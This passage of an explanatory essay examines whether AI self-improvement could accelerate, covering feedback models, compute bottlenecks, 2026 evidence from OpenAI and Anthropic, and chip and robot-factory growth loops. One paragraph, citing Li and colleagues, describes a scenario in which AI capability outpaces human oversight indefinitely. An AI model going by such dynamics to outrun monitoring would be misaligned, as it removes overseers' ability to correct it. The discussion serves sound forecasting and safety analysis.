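The time an improvement takes to produce further gains also matters when nobody expects progress to become infinite. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates what happens after a single small gain. Suppose a company finds a trick that puts its AI 1% ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The better AI makes research more productive, and some of that extra productivity remains after testing and integration and improves the next AI. But further progress is also slightly harder, because the company has used up some of the easier ideas.

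Burtsev combines these effects in a reproduction number, R, like the one that epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects:

R = χa / σ

Here a is the boost that better AI gives to research, χ is the share of the boost that survives the development process, and σ is the rate at which progress gets harder. If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 1, then R is 1.5. A small lead grows from one development cycle to the next when R is above 1 and fades when R is below 1.

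More computing power or more staff speeds up research but, in his basic model, leaves R unchanged, because both the feedback and the hardening happen faster. As research speeds up, the growth rate of a small gain approaches a maximum of ln R / τ, where τ is the delay before the gain comes back as better research. At that maximum, each trip round the loop takes a time τ and multiplies the gain by R, so the gain doubles every τ × ln 2 / ln R.

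| R | Doubling time with a 3-month delay | Doubling time with a 2-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 22 months | 14.5 years |
| 1.5 | 5.1 months | 3.4 years |
| 2 | 3 months | 2 years |

A big training run takes roughly three months, and a new chip design takes roughly two years. With R at 1.5, a gain would go round a loop with a two-year delay five times in a decade and grow 7.6-fold. With a three-month delay, it would go round 40 times and grow 11-million-fold, which is so much that R could not stay at 1.5 for that long. These are the fastest possible rates. If research is slow enough that a gain would fade by 63% over one delay without any feedback, the doubling times at R = 1.5 are nearly twice as long, about 10 months for the three-month delay and 6.5 years for the two-year delay.

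The rates describe small gains around an existing path, not the growth of total capability. An AI industry with R below 1 could still progress quickly, because people and new chips keep pushing it forward. Burtsev also measures capability on a logarithmic scale, by how cheaply an AI can do a fixed set of tasks, so steady progress already means exponentially falling costs.

In Burtsev's simulation without feedback, AI reaches the level he labels artificial general intelligence after 24 years and superintelligence after 96. With weak feedback, R never exceeds 1, but the AI reaches these levels 2.7 and 22 years earlier, respectively. In his strongest scenario, the gap between the two levels shrinks from 72 years to less than six months, and then R falls back below 1 as the remaining ideas get harder. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback to illustrate different kinds of behaviour and did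 not estimate it from data, so the years are not forecasts.

Hardware can slow such a process by limiting capacity as well as by causing delays. In another scenario, Burtsev assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing as general intelligence, and that the available computing grows at a continuous rate of 25% a year. If there is eight times the computing that general intelligence needs when the software becomes good enough for it, hardware never holds back progress. If there is only twice as much, the wait for superintelligence grows from about 12 years to nearly 16. R can stay the same in both cases, because the hardware limits how much AI anyone can run, not how well improvements feed back.

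### Four meanings of "bounded"

People who say that a feedback loop is bounded may mean any of four things.

| Meaning | What it rules out | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| No infinity | Infinite ability at a finite date | Growth faster than any exponential |
| A capped growth rate | Doubling times that keep shrinking | Fourfold growth every year |
| A ceiling on the level | Growth past a certain height | Reaching that height within months |
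| Slow enough for people to respond | Change that outruns laws and safety work | Enormous change over many decades |

A minimum generation time guarantees only that growth can't become infinite in a finite time. The growth rate is capped only if each generation's improvement is also limited, as in the two-year chip example if every generation doubled performance. A ceiling on the level eventually reached usually comes from physics or from running out of ideas, and it can be very high. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that software efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI takes over AI research, which equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace of about one order of magnitude a year.

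Whether people can respond depends on how fast they act as well as how fast the AI improves. Suppose a government needs two years to pass a law and start enforcing it. If AI doubles in ability every two years, the law will apply to a system twice as capable as the one lawmakers had in mind. If AI doubles every six months, the system will be 16 times as capable. In both cases, the growth rate is capped and ability never becomes infinite.

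Ord gives an even milder example, in which AI only makes research ten times faster. The growth curve would keep the same shape, but each year would bring what would otherwise have been a decade of progress. Chan and colleagues worry that defences would lag behind threats at such speeds, since AI could design a vaccine quickly but people would still have to manufacture and distribute it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that the world would have to settle major questions far faster than its institutions are built to do.

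Solomonoff saw this problem in his own model. He set the infinity aside and predicted only that the scientific community, people and machines together, would grow at least 100-fold in 11 years, an average of about 52% a year. Felten says computing power grew faster than that for decades, at 60% a year. But Solomonoff thought a community 100 times as large might produce in a single year a century of inventions, such as relativity, nuclear weapons and large computers, though a person might need years to understand any one of them.

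An infinity in a model also doesn't always mean that people can't keep up. Ord describes an AI that makes mistakes less and less often until it makes none. The average time between its failures goes to infinity on the day its reliability reaches 100%, but this only means that the AI has become perfect at one set of tasks.

Li and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which AI capability grows exponentially, without reaching infinity in finite time, but oversight, the work of monitoring and controlling AI, still falls behind. The growth rate stays constant because an ever-larger share of the AI workforce moves from capability research to oversight, where research has much steeper diminishing returns. If both quantities start at 1, oversight has reached only 140 by the time capability reaches 10,000, even though 99% of the workforce is then working on oversight. They warn that comparing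 the two numbers is only a rough way to judge whether oversight is adequate. In this example, though, the gap keeps widening for as long as growth continues, and slowing the whole process would only delay it.

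## Can software keep improving on fixed hardware?

If better algorithms alone can keep AI improving, an intelligence explosion could start on the chips that companies already own, and the wait for new chips from TSMC would not slow it at first. If algorithms keep improving only while computing power grows, software progress would also be limited by how fast fabs and power stations can be built.

The historical record can't settle this question, because no leading lab has ever worked with a fixed stock of chips. According to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and the staff of leading labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Meanwhile, better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a model to a given level by roughly two-thirds each year. Nobody knows how much of that improvement would have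 happened without new chips.

### Ideas and experiments

AI research needs labour, from people or AIs who think of ideas and write the code to test them, and compute to run the tests. People who believe in a compute bottleneck think research can't speed up much without more compute for experiments, however many AIs supply the labour.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a lab that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher.

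Suppose a lab has 100 ideas a month and can run 100 experiments a month. If σ is zero, every idea needs exactly one experiment. Ten times as many researchers would produce 1,000 ideas a month, but the lab could still test only 100, so progress wouldn't speed up. If σ is infinite, thought can replace computation completely, because a researcher can work out what an experiment would have shown. In that case, if researchers and computation each provide half of the lab's progress today, ten times as many researchers would make progress 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1).

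The dividing line is σ = 1. Above it, extra labour can speed up research without limit, and below it there is a ceiling. The standard formula for the cases in between, with compute fixed and the two inputs weighted equally, is

speed = (½ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and L is research labour as a multiple of today's.

| Research labour | σ = 1 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
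| 10 times | 3.2 times as fast | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 | 2 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 20 | 5.5 | 2 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 32 | 5.7 | 2 |

A lab that reached its maximum speed of progress would then slow down again. Ideas get harder to find, so each further improvement would take more experiments, and the lab's fixed hardware would limit how many it could run.

### Twenty-seven data points

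Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research itself. Their data covered 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024 from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. For each company-year, they estimated the average wage, the rental price of compute, the number of employees and the amount of research compute. They then checked how compute per employee changed as labour became more expensive relative to compute.

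The slope of that relationship, σ, was 2.58, so when the relative price of labour doubled, the labs used about six times as much compute per employee (2^2.58 ≈ 6). On this estimate, compute and labour are good substitutes and there is no ceiling.

But it may be better to count experiments than raw computation. A trick that works on a tiny model can fail on a huge one, so a lab may need to run tests close to the size of its largest models, and those tests take more compute as the models grow. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead, they estimated σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers add nothing.

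Both results come from the same history. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs bought so much of it that wages fell as a share of their costs, which looks like substitution. But the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages, and labs kept paying it instead of relying on more people.

If σ is above 1, a software explosion depends on the growth threshold from the previous section. If σ is below 1, it also requires ideas to get easier to find as the field advances, in which case human researchers alone could set off an explosion on today's chips. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible. Whether an explosion is possible therefore depends almost entirely on which version of their model is right, and they don't claim to know. They do point out that if the first version were right, adding the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result,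 but it changed the result completely.

The data are too weak to support a firm conclusion either way. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job adverts. The weakest figure is research compute. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later Epoch AI estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs took 10%. That is a ratio of 9 to 1, 27 times the one Whitfill and Wu used.

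Because the method uses only changes, a constant error of any size would do little harm, but a ratio that shifted over the years would do much more, especially to the second version. Assuming a constant ratio means assuming that every lab could run the same number of frontier experiments every year, so this input never varied.

### Davidson's reply

Tom Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls a rough research note, responds to a different version of the argument. Epoch AI had taken an estimate of σ = 0.7 from American manufacturing and concluded that a software explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold.

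Much of it concerns how far such estimates can be extrapolated. Economists measured σ in industries where the ratio of labour to machinery varied about twofold, while an explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. They also measured the effect of hiring more workers, not of workers becoming cleverer or thinking faster. In a small survey that Davidson cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would speed up about sixfold if every researcher were as good as their company's best one.

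Estimates over longer periods also tend to give a higher σ, possibly because companies need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. That takes people years, but Davidson thinks fast-thinking AIs might do it in days or weeks.

Davidson also argues from the ceilings in the table. If σ were 0.5, an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could only double the pace of progress. He considers any ceiling below tenfold implausible and doubts that it is even as low as thirtyfold, because such researchers could run smaller experiments, stop the hopeless ones early and optimise every layer of the software. He therefore thinks σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1. He argues that in that range a bottleneck would hardly matter until AI labour was several orders of magnitude greater than the human contribution.

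When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability, so the number of experiments isn't fixed even if the hardware is. A sceptic would say that only near-frontier experiments count, and better algorithms don't let a lab run more of those. Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen sharply over the past ten years, because training runs grew much faster than the supply of AI chips, yet algorithms kept improving.

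That answer is weaker than it looks because the labs' staff and total compute were growing quickly during those ten years, and either could have made up for the missing experiments. Some evidence also suggests that small experiments are poor substitutes for large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and others, which found that algorithms for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale.

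In the extreme version of this effect, a model's ability is T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this limit may be avoidable. Labs may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they were scaling up, and might have found others if they had needed them.

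Another difficulty is that AIs doing research need chips too, so they compete with experiments for a fixed supply. Davidson gives a toy example in which countless AIs work through a neural network's arithmetic themselves and so need no experiments. He accepts that this isn't feasible, and it would not save any computation, since the AIs would use far more than the experiment. AIs are already taking up more of the chips used for research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

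He bases his claim about ceilings on conversations with AI researchers and his own judgement, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. Even within his preferred range, the value of σ makes a considerable difference. With a thousand times today's labour, research goes 32 times as fast at σ = 1 but only 10 times as fast at σ = 0.83.

Davidson's conclusion is more cautious than some of his arguments. He tentatively estimates a 10% to 40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

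### Returns to research, and the room left

Even without a bottleneck, a software explosion requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to produce more than one doubling of software efficiency. Davidson and Houlden, in the Forethought study of how quick and big such an explosion would be, estimate about 1.2 doublings, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each doubling of efficiency takes 89% as long as the one before. At 3.6 it takes 61% as long, and at 0.4 it takes 2.8 times as long.

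The central figure is three times the bottom of the range and a third of the top, so it reflects the width of the uncertainty as much as any measurement. If every value in the range were equally likely on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true value is above 1 would be about 58%. Forethought puts the chance that progress would accelerate at roughly 50%. Whitfill and Wu describe the underlying evidence on research returns as imperfect and mixed. Davidson now thinks the assumption of σ = 1 in Forethought's earlier work was probably slightly too generous.

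Forethought also estimates that software could still improve by 12 to 13 orders of magnitude. This estimate is much less certain than the ceilings on chips, because physicists can calculate the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but nobody has a comparable figure for the best possible learning algorithm. Even if the room for improvement is that large, it helps only if labs can find the improvements with the experiments they are able to run.

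### Fifteen per cent

Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid the dispute over σ by measuring the whole loop. They use three quantities to assess whether AI progress could speed itself up with no growth in staff or chips.

They use 1 for the payoff from research, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the effect of efficiency on ability, which is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index when effective compute rises 2.7-fold. The index combines many benchmark scores. The last quantity, x, is how much research effort rises when AI gains one point on the index, and nobody has measured it well. The loop accelerates on its own if 1 × 6.5 × x is greater than 1, so x must be above about 0.15.

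Each extra point must therefore make AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had raised its research productivity by at least 15%.

The actual estimate starts in February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent and studies couldn't yet show that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the best Claude model at that time. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4).

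Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and employs Cunningham, urges great caution about it and about the twofold gain in its own survey. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research takes the figure to mean that AI helps as much as if every employee did four hours' work, meetings included, in one hour, and considers that very unlikely. A twofold gain would be only about 4% a point. Researchers' time is also only one input to research, so research as a whole speeds up by less than the researchers do.

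All of this pushes the estimate further below the threshold, but the threshold itself is less certain. The payoff of 1 assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year for the whole process of building a model. Using that figure in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. If research effort is growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, the threshold rises to about 23%. Their conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but published estimates of its inputs differ by enough to reverse it.

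They also expect x to keep rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Crossing the threshold might still produce only a spurt. Suppose half the cost of training a model comes from a part of the process that AI is good at improving. Even if AI eliminated that cost, overall efficiency would only double, and further progress would depend on the other half. Gains from faster kernels, such as those AI wrote for Jalapeño, are probably limited in the same way, because a kernel that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can get at most twice as fast.

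### The acceleration of 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which reports previously undisclosed figures for its models' loss on the company's own code. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text, which is what it learns to do during pretraining. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If the scale uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between 2.5 equally likely tokens, and the newer model's to a choice between 2.1.

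The newsletter writer thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then fell steeply from GPT-5.3 onwards. METR calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

Part of the acceleration may come from how OpenAI measured it. Toby Ord, whose theorem on generation times appeared in the previous section, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, and its figures may not correct for that. If the new tokens are longer on average, each is harder to predict, and some real progress before 2026 wouldn't show. The same newsletter says the acceleration is probably not an artefact, but acknowledges that OpenAI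 tested on a small amount of data.

If the acceleration is real, AI research on AI explains only a little of it so far. OpenAI attributes most of it to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. The curve is therefore very weak evidence about whether software can keep improving on fixed hardware. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, is conceivable as soon as 2027. But he accepts that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, which is the main point of the compute-bottleneck argument.

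The evidence from Anthropic points more strongly to AI. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on its version of the capabilities index at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this. It attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, but found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

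METR warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it favours tasks that are easy to check, and that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, but has little confidence in that finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the finding. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of the conclusions but says it's hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

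METR's statement about compute concerns training runs, not research compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. In the model he borrows, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs rose 1.9-fold, progress would be 1.9 times as fast, but with the extra labour alone it would be only 1.4 times as fast (1.9^0.55). Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. His argument rests on Anthropic's incentives, whereas METR saw internal data on compute, so his figure is a serious possibility rather than a correction.

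Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Labs developed that technique with far less help from AI than they have now.

### Newman's case for a fizzle

Steve Newman's *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* (Am I Stronger Yet?), written when GPT-4 was the leading model, argues against an AI explosion. Newman imagines a factory that spends $10 million a year making widgets and pays $5 million for a process that is 3% more efficient. The process saves $300,000 a year, so it takes more than 16 years to repay its cost. The savings pay for more research, but each round returns less than it cost. Newman also notes that teachers teach other teachers, and better chips run the software that designs chips, yet neither process has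 led to runaway growth.

He then estimates that automating half of the tasks in AI research would be like doubling the number of researchers, and that automating 90% would be like having ten times as many. If AI did everything, the supply of GPUs would limit how many AI researchers could run, and he guesses that the workforce would grow about 100-fold. But these researchers would lack the computing power to test all their ideas. They would also have used up the easy improvements, and human writing couldn't teach them to do better than people. Newman could imagine automation doubling the speed of progress for several years, or merely maintaining the existing pace.

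By the substitution formula, 100 times the labour would make research ten times as fast at σ = 1 but only about four times as fast at σ = 0.71, so Newman's guess implies a tight bottleneck. Events since then have gone against him in some ways. Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed while AI still works mainly as an assistant. In mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, models have gone well beyond what human writing could have taught them. But Newman also expected progress to come as a series of curves that flatten out until somebody finds a new method. That fits OpenAI's record fairly well, since pretraining stalled for almost three years while reasoning models carried progress forward.

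His worry about messy tasks that nobody can check automatically persists in a newer form. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI to argue that the length of real research tasks AI can complete grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark-based forecasts predicted. If so, AI could speed up the measurable parts of research while the other parts limited overall progress.

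Newman proposed comparing how fast AI improves with how fast research spending grows. If progress continues only because spending keeps growing exponentially, he would count that as evidence against an explosion, since spending has to level off eventually. By that test the evidence of 2026 is inconclusive, because progress sped up while the labs were also buying more chips. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more direct test, in which a lab would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare what they achieve. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

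## What happens if AI also takes over chip research and factories?

The compute bottleneck matters most to an AI that has to work with whatever chips people give it. If AI also researched better chips and ran the factories that make them, its progress would increase the supply of computing power. That would ease the bottleneck, but every improvement to the hardware would still have to be manufactured.

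### Three kinds of explosion

In *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) combine the three feedback loops into three possible intelligence explosions and estimate the chance that progress would accelerate in each. Progress accelerates if each advance of a given size, such as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, takes less time than the one before.

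| Explosion | What AI has to do | Chance that the added loop accelerates by itself | Chance for the whole combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research on algorithms, training data and ways to use trained models | 50% | 50% |
| AI-technology | Also the research and design work of Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and similar companies | 65% | 75% |
| Full-stack | Also build and run the chip factories, using robots | 80% | 90% |

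They call this a rough research note and say they have limited confidence in its methods. The chances apply only once AI has fully automated the work in question, and they leave out regulation, cultural resistance and anything else people might do to slow AI down, which would include a war that cut off the chip supply. The real chances are therefore lower.

The combinations score higher because returns add up. A loop's returns are the number of times its output doubles when the cumulative effort put into it doubles. Progress accelerates if that number is above 1. Suppose software had returns of 0.5 and chip research 0.7. Neither would accelerate alone, but their combined returns would be 1.2, so together they would accelerate. Doubling the effort on both would multiply effective compute by 2^1.2, or about 2.3.

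If the three loops were independent, the chance that at least one accelerated would be 96.5% (1 − 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.2). Davidson and colleagues put it at 90%, and they expect the loops to succeed or fail together to some extent. All three would weaken if extra intelligence turned out to be little help with research, and both chip loops would weaken if extra computing power stopped making AI smarter.

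People who expect a software explosion usually expect it to last three to 12 months and start in a world that otherwise looks like today's, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. Others, many of them economists, doubt the software loop but expect chips and robots to drive a gradual acceleration over five to 20 years. Epoch AI's GATE model, which starts when AI can do 10% of economically important tasks, fits the second view. With its default assumptions, world output doubles within five years and is 30 times larger after 15. According to Forethought's earlier paper on the three loops, a software explosion would by default concentrate power in one country or company, while a full-stack explosion would spread it across many countries and industries.

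### Eighteen times as many researchers

The estimate for chip research depends heavily on the history of Moore's Law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, while the pace of doubling stayed the same. They estimated how many researchers the industry could have hired by dividing the total research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment makers by the average pay of graduates.

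The same figures can be read as very encouraging. Density doubled about 21.5 times in 43 years, while effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings (2^4.2 ≈ 18). So each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of density (21.5 / 4.2 ≈ 5.1).

Bloom and colleagues ask what a fixed number of researchers could achieve. Each doubling of chip density made the next one about 14% harder (18^(1/21.5) ≈ 1.14), so with the 1971 workforce each doubling would have taken 14% longer than the last. By 2014 density would have doubled about ten times instead of 21. Ideas got harder to find, and the industry kept up its pace only by hiring more researchers.

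In the optimistic case, better chips supply the researchers. When chips become twice as good, the same number of chips can run twice as many AI researchers, and the next doubling needs only 14% more work. Each doubling would then take 57% as long as the one before (1.14 / 2). Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on the 2017 version of the paper, finds it odd that anyone expected constant effort to be enough. It puts chip density by then at 32 million times the 1970 level and considers it unsurprising that doubling it again would take 25 times the researchers.

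The figure of five depends on whose research counts. In their working paper, Bloom and colleagues tried several definitions.

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 | Doublings of density per doubling of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, weighted by each firm's share of chip patents | 8 times | 7.2 |
| Baseline | 18 times | 5.2 |
| Broad, with less weight on conglomerates | 26 times | 4.6 |
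| Intel alone | 347 times | 2.5 |

Intel was a tiny company in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending, so its growth exaggerates the rise in effort. Even so, the returns stay well above 1. Density is also an imperfect measure of what AI needs from a chip. Using the published paper's broader measure of the semiconductor industry's productivity, 80,000 Hours calculates that doubling investment multiplied output by 5.6. That is about 2.5 doublings, compared with about five for density.

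### More thinkers, the same laboratories

Moore's Law advanced while companies spent more on machines and materials as well as researchers, and the spending that Bloom and colleagues counted includes all three. An AI that took over chip research would at first increase only the research effort, and there is no period on record when research effort grew alone.

Davidson and colleagues try to correct for this. They start from returns of about 5 for all inputs, based on Davidson's earlier work on how much computation a dollar buys, and assume that thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to chip research. That lowers the returns to 3 (0.6 × 5). They double this to 6 because better chips also allow a company to train smarter models, which makes the AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous. They then cut it to about 4 because the easiest discoveries come first, and lower it further to account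 for experts who think current chip technology is near its limits. They don't give a final number, but consider it "comfortably above 1".

If thinking's share of the inputs were 20% instead of 60%, the same steps would give about 1.3 before the final cut. So the conclusion depends little on the 60% and more on an unstated assumption that thinking can replace equipment without limit. With a 60% share, a thousand times as many thinkers count as 63 times the research effort (1,000^0.6), even if they share the same laboratories.

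If thought and equipment were poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, no number of AI researchers could speed up chip research more than 2.5-fold (1 / 0.4). Research effort would then stop growing, whatever the returns had been over the previous 40 years. Davidson responds to the compute bottleneck by arguing that clever researchers design smaller and better experiments, which also applies to chip research. But a software team can shrink a test by training a smaller model, while testing a new transistor requires a wafer made in a fab.

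Historical data may also overstate the productivity of chip research. Bloom and colleagues note that a discovery in another branch of materials science can improve chips, and such gains appear in their data as higher research productivity. This doesn't undermine their finding that productivity fell, but forecasts based on the data could overestimate what AI would achieve by speeding up chip research without also speeding up the neighbouring fields.

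The uncertainty over equipment may explain why economists put more weight on production. In a review of the macroeconomics of advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would greatly raise economic growth. Automating research would speed up this rise in growth but might not cause it by itself.

### Robots that build robots

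The argument for the production loop is that if doubling the number of robots and factories doubles their output of new robots and factories, the system grows exponentially, with returns of exactly 1. Any improvement in technology raises the returns above 1, and growth then accelerates. Scarce raw materials lower the returns, though in the past innovation has more than made up for this. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and MacAskill, argues that there is better reason to expect recursive self-improvement in physical industry than in software.

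How fast such a system would double depends partly on how much it produces relative to its existing stock and how quickly that stock wears out. Suppose that for every $100 of factories, machines and robots a country has, it produces $89 of such goods a year after paying for materials, and $10 of the stock wears out. If it reinvests all the output, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 79% a year and doubles in 0.88 years (ln 2 / 0.79).

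Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, did this for the whole American economy. He used the government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to forecast America's 1950 steel needs to within a couple of percentage points. Binder assumes that AI can do all human work but that no other technology improves. His more detailed calculation, *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1*, adds one complication at a time. The table shows the results for plants that run around the clock, except for normal maintenance.

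| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Robots at $30,000 each, plus the computing to run them | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels cost twice as much | 0.70 | 1 year |
| Buildings take an average of six months to come into use and equipment takes one month | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

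The price of the robots hardly matters, because a $30,000 robot that replaced human labour at $30 an hour, day and night, would pay for itself in about six weeks. Growth is slow today because the number of workers is fixed, so there is little point in building factories that nobody can staff. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, Binder later estimates a doubling time of four to eight months, assuming factories can change their methods to suit cheap robot labour.

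These are top speeds for an economy that already consists mostly of machinery, construction and metalworking. Growth from today's economy would be slower at first. Binder expects total production to take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation to take about four.

The calculation is also a poor guide to fabs. An average delay of six months is reasonable for a warehouse or a car plant (Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days), but a leading-edge fab now takes three to five years to reach full production. If the economy doubled every 1.2 years and a fab took four, each new fab would have to meet demand ten times as high as when construction started (2^(4/1.2) ≈ 10). For every fab in operation, the economy would need about nine under construction. It might be able to afford this, since data centres are only 0.5% of its output in Binder's model. But planners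 would have to commit to fabs three doublings ahead of demand, while the designs those fabs were meant to print kept changing.

The fruit fly is often used to show how much faster replication could be. It copies its brain and body in about a week, as 80,000 Hours points out, and Forethought's conversation discusses weekly doubling times for industry. The fly shows that physics allows such speeds, but it grows from food that other living things have already made. That makes it a better model for a robot assembly line stocked with parts than for an economy that starts from ore.

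### Copper, oil and printing machines

For a long time, shortages of most minerals would not stop the production loop. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even large rises in its cost have a small effect. Copper is one of the harder cases. The ore that miners dug contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. In an economy ten times as large, the worst ore in use would contain about 0.15%, and mining a tonne of copper would take roughly 3.3 times as much equipment as it does today. Below about 0.1%, the copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock instead of separate mineral grains, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Long before ore got that poor, manufacturers could switch much of their wiring to aluminium, which is far more abundant.

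Dysprosium, a metal that keeps the magnets in motors working at high temperatures, comes mixed with other rare earths. A fast-growing robot industry might have to mine 50 to 100 times the weight of the dysprosium it needed and throw away or store the rest. Motors can work without dysprosium, but the common substitute magnets store only about a tenth as much energy.

Oil would run short first. Building the factories and machines for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the remaining reserves. Switching to solar panels and batteries, at the costs Binder expects in 2030, would lower the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.45 and lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 4*, energy production is the tightest bottleneck with current technology, because its equipment takes so long to produce enough to replace itself.

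For chips, scarce machines are a more immediate problem than scarce metals. Only ASML and its specialised suppliers can make extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, but an input-output table doesn't show this limit because it measures purchases in dollars. Robots could in principle learn to make these machines, but the loop would then have to include making the optics, lasers and measuring instruments as well as running the fab. If robots couldn't make one of those parts, the loop could grow no faster than people could increase production of that part.

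### Chips that pay for more chips

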